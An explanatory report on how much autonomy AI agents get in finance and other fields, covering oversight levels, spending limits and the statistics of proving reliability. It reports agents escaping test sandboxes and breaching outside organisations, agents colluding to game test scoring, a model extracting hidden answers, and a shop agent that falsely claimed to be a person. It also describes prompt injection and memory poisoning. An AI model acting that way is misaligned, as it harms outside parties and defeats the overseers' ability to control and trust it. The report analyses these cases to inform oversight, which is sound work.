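Finance has better survey data than most industries because its regulators ask firms about AI about every two years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. About a quarter of the uses with automated decisions were semi-autonomous, meaning that people handled the critical or ambiguous cases.

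The Bank of England published the new edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents, and 80% of those 105 had deployed at least one agent. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the figures by type of agent. The shares overlap because a firm can use several types.

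| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Likely level of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | Level 1 or 2 |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | Level 3 or 4 |
| Act, with approval for certain actions | 22% | Level 2 for those actions; level 3 or 4 for the rest |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | Level 3 or 4 |

The 2% figures in the two surveys can't be compared directly, because the 2024 figure is a share of AI uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. The 2026 figure also represents only about two of 105 firms. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 7%. The results describe the participating firms rather than the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. Counting firms also ignores how many AI systems each one uses. The ten largest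 users had 43% of all the AI systems in the survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

The 2% also understates how many firms have agents at level 4. The survey's 46% includes agents that act within predefined rules, and some of these, such as trading algorithms, may have nobody reviewing their decisions. According to CIO Dive, a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. Differences in definition probably explain much of the contrast with the survey.

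British firms are most cautious about letting agents handle money. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, whereas 16% already used them to send customers automated messages. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. This presumably refers to newer AI systems, not conventional trading algorithms.

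In the CCAF's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a worldwide survey by a research centre at the University of Cambridge, 81% of financial firms were adopting AI. About 40% of industry respondents described their adoption as advanced, compared with 20% of regulators. According to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, the report concludes that "traditional manual oversight" is a poor fit for AI in finance and that errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated. Anthropic's experiment supports this when a person gives many small approvals in a row. The argument is less convincing for a business loan, where a loan officer has hours to examine one file.

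In a survey of 300 banking leaders conducted for SAS and Microsoft, 76% expected autonomous credit and risk decisions at scale by 2031, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). However, 42% of the banks had no defined kill switch for models that cross preset boundaries. Because both sponsors sell AI systems, the forecast calls for more caution than the kill switch figure.

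### Why organisations stop short of level 4

Anthropic believes its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One piece of evidence it cites is a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. But the five hours is how long a person would need, not how long the model ran, and the test only requires the model to succeed half the time. Few companies would let an agent work unattended if half its results were wrong.

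An organisation may also gain little from removing the last reviewer. If an employee at the furniture shop needs five minutes to write a reply but one minute to check the agent's draft, 600 emails a day take 10 hours of work instead of 50. Removing the check saves the other 10 hours but exposes the shop to every error the employee would have caught. The shop already gets 80% of the possible saving at level 2, so it can reasonably stay there until the agent's errors are rare enough or do little enough damage. A market maker cannot keep this check because it cannot wait for approval.

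A business that deploys an agent often lacks the information to justify giving it more independence. Staufer and colleagues point out that the provider of an enterprise platform cannot foresee every way customers will use it, while customers cannot inspect the underlying model. A vendor can offer a setting for unattended operation at almost no risk to itself, but the customer has to decide whether that setting is safe for its own records, staff and clients. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, FCA guidance states that a financial firm remains responsible even when it buys the system from someone else.

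At banks and insurers, that decision goes through risk departments. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that their caution may delay deployment, partly because they lack staff with the right skills and partly because they want to be able to demonstrate compliance. Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was necessary. Several thought firms should rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, since agents make it harder to keep a human in the loop.

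Many users also keep a product's default settings, so a vendor that changes them can alter how thousands of people supervise their agents without any of them deciding to. Anthropic initially left the classifier optional for enterprise customers to give administrators time to review the change.

Some companies have kept the human decision but moved it to the end of the job. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight with Anthropic's classifier, and the agents return finished code by morning for engineers to review. The commands run at level 4, and the review is at level 2. This works for code because changes do not affect the shared program until somebody merges them. It would not work for a payment or a customer email, which takes effect as soon as the agent sends it.

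## Why limits are harder to set for general-purpose agents

A firm that wants an agent to send payments or emails unattended has to set limits beforehand, as trading firms do. But most of what a general-purpose agent does has no price or quantity to limit.

### Closed and open action sets

A system's action set is everything it is able to do. A trading algorithm has a closed action set, meaning that its designers can list the actions in advance. It can buy, sell or cancel, and each order has a size and a price. With 10,000 possible prices and 10,000 possible sizes, there are 200 million possible buy and sell orders for one stock. The risk of an order generally rises with its size and its distance from the market price, so if an order for 1,000 shares is acceptable, an order for 500 at the same price usually is too. Designers can therefore set one limit on size and another on distance from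 the market price, instead of reviewing every possible order.

An agent that can run code, send messages and spend money has an open action set. Nobody could list every email it might write, and emails have no natural order from safe to dangerous. Code widens the set because the agent can write a program that does something its developers never considered. The set also changes over time. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warning that agents' capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

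Suppose the furniture shop from the previous section lets its agent order stock, answer customers and tidy the shop's files. The owner sets limits of 50 chairs per order, 200 emails a day and 500 deleted files a day.

| Task | Intended action | Mistake | Does the limit catch the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock | Order 20 chairs | Order 2,000 chairs | Yes |
| Answering customers | Tell a customer when her sofa will arrive | Send her another customer's address and phone number | No, because each is one email |
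| Tidying files | Delete 300 duplicate photos | Delete the only copies of 300 invoices | No, because each is 300 files |

Lowering the last limit to 100 files would save 200 of the invoices, but it would block most of the legitimate clean-up. To catch the bad email or deletion, software has to check what the message reveals or whether another copy of the file exists. Some of these checks are easy to write, but each covers only one kind of mistake, which the owner has to anticipate. A classifier like the one in Claude Code covers many more kinds, but it is sometimes wrong.

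### Late results, permanent actions and hostile text

A trading firm can calculate its profit or loss every second and halt a strategy that loses too much. An agent that researches suppliers for a week has no comparable running score. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, points out that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. If a task takes 300 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it will complete about 74% of tasks without an error. At 99.5% per step, that falls to about 22%. These figures are pessimistic because they assume that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. But without a running score, the firm using the agent may not discover an error until the task ends.

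A score that is easier to calculate can make matters worse. If the shop rates its agent by the number of complaints it closes, the agent may close complaints without solving them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system finds a shortcut that raises its score without achieving the goal.

Many of an agent's actions are also permanent. A trader can sell an unwanted position, perhaps at a loss, but nobody can make a customer forget an address she has read. Firms can make some actions reversible, for instance by keeping deleted files in a folder for 30 days. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes is less useful, because it only helps if somebody reads them in that time.

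The third difficulty is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Rivals can mislead a trading algorithm with orders they intend to cancel, but they can't give it a new task. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a customer's email as one stream of text, and may follow a sentence in the email as if the owner had written it. The malicious web pages that made the browser agent Comet carry out commands worked this way. The Financial Stability Board also warns of memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in the records an agent consults and can influence its behaviour long afterwards. The shop can't solve the problem by having its agent ignore text from strangers, because its job includes reading their emails.

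### An agent that ran a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, let an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers on the office messaging system. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

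The agent found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's value fell most steeply when it bought many cubes and sold them at a loss. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. After a customer questioned this, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then brought them back within days.

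A rule against selling below cost would have prevented the losses on the cubes, but no obvious numerical limit would have prevented other failures. For a time, the agent told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie, and Anthropic could not fully explain that episode.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reported much better results that December. The shop had expanded to New York and London and now rarely had a losing week. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given the agent better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the agent research prices and delivery times before replying to a request. Customers then paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic.

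The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, partly because the customers, Anthropic staff, had grown tired of haggling. It does offer some evidence about using one agent to supervise another. Anthropic added a "CEO" agent to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

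Both agents also nearly committed the shop to an illegal contract. An employee proposed fixing a price for onions in January, and the CEO agent drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each, or $260. If the price had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed the employee $60. No sensible spending limit would have blocked such a small contract, but a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The agents cancelled the plan only after another employee told them about the law. Separately, the shop's agent offered to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

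Even in this phase, the agent could not pay for purchases itself, a restriction meant to ensure that it always checked with a person first. Purchases were at level 2 on the oversight scale, while most prices and replies to customers were at level 4. People still had to deliver the goods and get the agents out of trouble. Many of the tests were deliberate attempts to trick the agents, so an ordinary shop would probably see fewer such failures, though its customers would also have more to gain from fraud.

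### When laboratories' agents left their permitted scope

The shop's mistakes cost little, and the people who could correct them were in the same office. In 2026, agents at AI laboratories went beyond the limits of their tests and affected outside organisations.

The most serious known case was the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment that should have been isolated from the internet. The agents got around this isolation and broke into parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

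METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined the attack, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). These estimates are uncertain because the records were incomplete and METR used AI agents to help analyse them. METR concluded that the agents had worked together to try to manipulate the test's scoring, a large-scale example of reward hacking. Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and found no effect on other customer-facing material, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, before OpenAI told it anything.

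Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. In July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

According to IBTimes UK's summary of a complaint by the state of California, another OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours until people stepped in. If so, an automatic stop would have shortened the incident far more than faster detection would have, as at Knight Capital.

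In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also suspended its most advanced training for 11 days, until 1 October, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées*.

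About three weeks after training resumed, OpenAI announced that it considered it responsible to train its frontier models without internet access, using a large stored collection of web pages instead. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, Anthropic objects that complex web research is hard to simulate offline and that isolating the training systems is difficult and expensive. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, but offline training does have a drawback, because a model that trains on stored pages gets less practice with websites that change or respond to what it does.

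California sued OpenAI on 16 November, seeking an injunction and financial penalties. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Some of the alleged incidents involved Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation. IBTimes UK notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

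These incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents exceed their limits. We can't calculate a rate from 80 incidents without the total number of tests, and the July test measured hacking ability with safeguards reduced. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Still, a limit is dependable only if the agent can't change or bypass it, and the breach shows that an agent that can run code may be able to interfere with the controls around it. Trading limits largely avoid this problem because a trading algorithm can only send and cancel orders, so it can't raise its own position limit.

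### Proposed limits for agents that handle money

The Financial Stability Board's consultation of 10 June offers financial firms a menu of practices rather than binding rules. For agents that carry out transactions, especially with customers' money, it suggests these controls:

- a person's approval, or authorisation by two people, for any transaction above a certain value
- restricted access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment
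- a record of every transaction the agent makes

It also recommends more general boundaries. Firms should list which actions are prohibited and which need approval, and limit an agent's contact with outside systems until they are confident it can use those systems safely. They should give an agent only the permissions its task requires (the principle of least privilege). If an agent that handles refunds starts searching unrelated customer records, monitoring should detect this.

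The consultation acknowledges that people cannot watch every decision in real time as the number of agents grows. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, it directs banks towards using AI for some of the monitoring. The evidence that AI can do this well is mixed. Anthropic's classifier caught many more dangerous commands than human testers did, but the shop's CEO agent approved most of what it should have questioned. The classifier had a narrower question to answer and did not also have to run a business.

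The final guidance, published on 15 October, puts more emphasis on human oversight. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the guidance calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The guidance also drops a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

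### How far the limits narrow the domain

For payments, these controls nearly recreate the closed action set of trading. Suppose an agent makes 90 payments a day below $500, averaging $50, and 10 above $500, averaging $1,500. If a person must approve every payment above $500, they check 10% of the payments but 77% of the money, which takes 20 minutes a day at two minutes per payment. A faulty agent could still make a thousand payments of $499. A daily limit of $5,000 on unapproved payments would leave room for the usual $4,500, and the firm could lose at most $5,000 a day on payments that nobody checked.

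The controls do less for actions whose harm doesn't depend on an amount of money:

| Control | Similar limit elsewhere | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above a set value | A trading firm's limit on order value | A small but illegal contract |
| No direct access to payments | Gateway control | A promise to a customer that the firm must honour |
| List of prohibited actions | A limit on which securities an algorithm may trade | A harmful action that nobody thought to list |
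| Least privilege | The approved roads of a robotaxi | Misuse of a permission the agent needs |
| Transaction records | An exchange's order records | Nothing, but people read them after the event |

Firms could also require approval for every irreversible action. In Anthropic's data on its customers' agents, only about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so an agent that takes 500 actions a day would ask for approval about four times, few enough for a person to read each request carefully. But the share varies widely between jobs. Every reply from an agent that answers customers is irreversible, so a person would have to approve all of them.

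How much these limits reduce an agent's usefulness also depends on its job. They hardly affect an agent that pays routine invoices, because most payments go through and the larger ones can wait until morning. An agent that negotiates with suppliers becomes much less useful, since it can't commit to anything until a person returns. Removing internet access makes prompt injection less likely but also prevents the agent from checking today's prices.

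The furniture shop could keep some of the agent's flexibility by limiting it to a fixed set of actions only where money moves. The agent would read a customer's email and fill in a refund form with an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary software would then check that the order exists, that the refund does not exceed the price and that the order has not already been refunded. If the software also checks who placed the order, a hidden instruction in the email could still trigger an undeserved refund, but not one larger than the customer's own purchase. A customer who wanted a new table leg instead would have to wait for an employee, because the form has no field for that request.

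## How much evidence unattended operation requires

Before the furniture shop lets its agent issue refunds overnight, the owner will want to know how often the agent makes mistakes. A month without mistakes may prove little if the agent completed few tasks, or if those tasks differ much from the ones it will handle next.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its trials, and the trials are independent, so that one outcome has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out any p that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest p that remains satisfies

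(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Showing that no more than 1 in 100,000 actions fail therefore takes 300,000 clean trials. The time this takes depends on how often the system acts:

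| System | To show at most 1 failure in 1,000 | To show at most 1 failure in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Agent answering 600 emails a day | 5 days | 500 days |
| Agent doing 20 tasks a day | 150 days | 41 years |
| Agent doing one project a week | 58 years | 5,750 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the agent doing 20 tasks a day would need about 474,000 tasks, or 65 years.

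Someone also has to check that each trial was free of failures. At five minutes per task, checking 300,000 tasks takes 25,000 hours, which would cost $1.8 million at $72 an hour. If reviewers catch only a share c of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(cn). The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If reviewers caught failures at that rate, the same bound would require 2.2 million trials instead of 300,000.

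### Copies that fail together

Software is easy to copy, so a company could run 1,000 copies of an agent at once and finish 300,000 tasks in 15 days. But the copies share a model and its weaknesses, so if one fails on a kind of request, the others probably will too.

Statisticians allow for this by using a smaller effective number of trials. If n trials come in batches of m similar tasks, and outcomes within a batch have correlation ρ (rho), they carry roughly as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. With batches of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.05, the 300,000 tasks count as only about 5,900 independent ones. This raises the bound from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

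There is good evidence that AI agents' outcomes cluster in this way. METR runs each agent several times on the same tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Repeating a task is therefore much less informative than trying a new one.

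The trading algorithm's five minutes are misleading for the same reason. All 300,000 orders went into the same market, perhaps on a calm afternoon, so they provide almost no evidence of how the algorithm behaves in a crash. If failures depend on the day's conditions, each day counts as a single trial. A year of 250 clean trading days only shows that bad days make up less than 1.2% of the total, or about three a year. Trading firms can accept this risk because their limits on orders and positions cap the loss on a bad day.

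Changes to the system weaken old evidence too. Knight Capital's router had run normally for years when new code reactivated a dormant function. AI models change more often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. An agent doing 20 tasks a day completes about 1,500 in that time, which is enough to bound its failure rate at 1 in 500, but by then its successor is out.

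### The miles needed to prove a car safe

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research institute RAND, applies this calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than theirs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

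Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would often fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, with only a 22% chance of having none. Measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock found that proof could take from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the comparison. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before a car went on sale.

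"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, puts the minimum at 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles have a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had driven close to that distance, 271 million driverless miles, by June 2026, but it accumulated those miles by carrying passengers for years before it had that much evidence.

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) estimated from RAND's graph that about 1 million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. A hundred cars could drive that in a year at 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and airbags will continue to stop most crashes from becoming fatal, whether a human or a computer is driving. Thomas (2016) replied that the comparison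 holds only if the autonomous cars encounter the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

Using crashes as a proxy also assumes that the share of crashes that are serious stays the same. Software could change that share by making a crash worse, as it did when a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over. Injuries and airbag deployments are better proxies because they are closer to the outcome that matters, though they take longer to accumulate.

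According to GlobalSpec, the RAND report's methods for supplementing road miles include simulators, accelerated testing, mathematical modelling and tests of particular scenarios. A simulator can present a car with a child running into the road 100,000 times in a night, which no fleet could do. This makes it very good at finding failures, but the reliability of a clean result depends on how realistic the simulated child is, and engineers can only simulate scenarios they have thought of.

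*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to the same mailing list, objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Engineers take extensive precautions when they build an autonomous car, so the miles add to confidence they already have. Suppose they think a system is either good, failing once in a million trials, or bad, failing once in 10,000. If they start out 90% sure that it is good, 30,000 trials without a failure reduce the probability that it is bad from 10% to about 0.6%. If they start out 50% sure, the same trials reduce that probability from 50% to about 5%. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but the result depends heavily on the quality of that evidence, and the post accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

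### What a time horizon measures

The most widely quoted measure of AI agents' reliability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an agent, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

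A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent can run alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from contractors who are new to the project, and an experienced employee might need much less time.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon has grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

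METR gave the warning because it was running out of hard tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and used estimates for the rest.

Cheating can distort the results even more. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted the cheating, and that METR considered no value in that range reliable. Cheating is a problem for any record of clean trials,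 because an automatic scorer may count a successful cheat as a success.

Horizons are also hard to compare with one another. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for these systems. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

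### From 50% to 99.9%

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how long a task an agent can complete at the higher success rates that unattended work requires. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the half-life is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human one day would succeed a quarter of the time on tasks that take two.

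If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). Setting this equal to a required success rate p and solving for t gives

horizon at p = T × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives about 5 hours at 80% success, 14 minutes at 99% and 83 seconds at 99.9%. At 99.999%, which corresponds to the failure rate of 1 in 100,000 used above, it gives less than one second.

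The real decline seems steeper. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth of 16 hours, while the formula gives a third. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the fraction is even smaller. A fifth is typical, since METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

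Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the failure rate change during a task, and the fit suggested that the rate falls as the task goes on. METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic. The table shows what each curve implies. The Weibull and log-logistic columns are calculated to match both values for Claude Mythos Preview.

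| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 63 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 4 seconds | 16 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the curves disagree most at the high reliability that unattended operation requires. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's evaluations involve roughly 1,000 runs. Even if a model passed every one and the runs were independent, the rule of three would only give 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.3%.

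Zhao also disputes that the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, each with its own constant failure rate. Nearly all successes on long tasks will be on easy ones, so the average failure rate will appear to fall with length even though no single task's rate does. A single curve can't separate these explanations, so Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising rate, as expected if errors compound, but they could also mean that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. The finding depends on assumptions that can't be tested with this data.

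### Whole projects and work that needs judgement

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score their answers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Professionals had already finished all 240 projects for pay, taking a median of 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

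In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The agents often delivered incomplete work or unusable files. These scores are out of date because they predate Claude Mythos Preview and other much stronger models.

They are still useful for testing whether time horizons apply to other work. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, which under Ord's formula implies a 3% chance of completing a median-length project. The actual score of 1.7% is close to that, though the shorter projects should have raised the average above it. For a horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives 61%. If current agents score far below that on the same projects, time horizons measured on software tasks are a poor predictor of performance on freelance work.

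METR has begun to test less clear-cut work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on an expanded set of tasks. Some take people far longer than any in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did improve at designing evaluations, reaching "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

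OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that time horizons estimated from METR's chart at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those at Google. Part of the gap may arise because task length is measured in human working time, and employees who know a project finish its tasks faster than METR's contractors would. That could plausibly explain a factor of a few, but hardly 33. A company that wants to know how an agent will perform on its own work therefore has to test it on that work.

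### When less evidence is enough

Horizons are growing so fast that today's values may soon be out of date. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that they now grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, though it expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks of that forecast, one estimate put it at 12 hours. If horizons at every success rate double every four months, the 99% horizon would reach an eight-hour working day in 20 to 31 months, depending on which of the three curves is right.

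Bounding an agent's failure rate at 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure, however capable the agent is. A more capable agent is more likely to complete that many trials without failing.

Checking an agent's work can reduce the number of trials needed. METR found in its original paper that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, and a coding agent can run tests before it submits its work. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 tasks without failing, which shows with 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 tasks. Its developers then plant 300 errors, and a separate checker catches them all, which shows with the same confidence that it misses at most 1 error in 100. If the agent's failures and the checker's misses are independent, at most 1 task in 100,000 ends in an undetected error. Showing this takes 3,300 trials instead of 300,000, although the combined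 confidence is closer to 90% than 95%.

The calculation fails if the agent and the checker make the same mistakes, which is likely when both run on the same model, as the two agents in Anthropic's shop did. The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. Few checkers catch 99% of errors, the rate needed to reduce failures by a factor of 100. Anthropic's classifier caught 89% of the planted commands, which would reduce failures by a factor of nine.

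Many tasks also don't need a failure rate anywhere near 1 in 100,000. If filing an email correctly saves 10 cents and misfiling it costs $2, the agent breaks even at a failure rate of 5%. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes only 60 trials without a failure, or three days at 20 tasks a day.

Limiting what an agent may do can therefore reduce the evidence needed. Suppose each refund the furniture shop's agent handles saves $1 of an employee's time, and a mistake costs the full amount. If the agent can refund up to $5,000, the owner needs to know that it fails less than once in 5,000 refunds. That takes 15,000 trials without a mistake, or about two years at 20 a day. With a cap of $100, the owner needs only 300 such trials, which take 15 days.

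## Who permits unattended decisions and who pays for errors

The furniture shop's owner can decide alone when the agent is reliable enough to issue refunds, because the shop pays for the agent's mistakes. A lender, a clinic or a taxi company can harm people who had no say in how it uses software. In those fields, the law often limits how far a system may act alone, however capable it is, and determines who pays for errors.

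### Duties to keep a person involved

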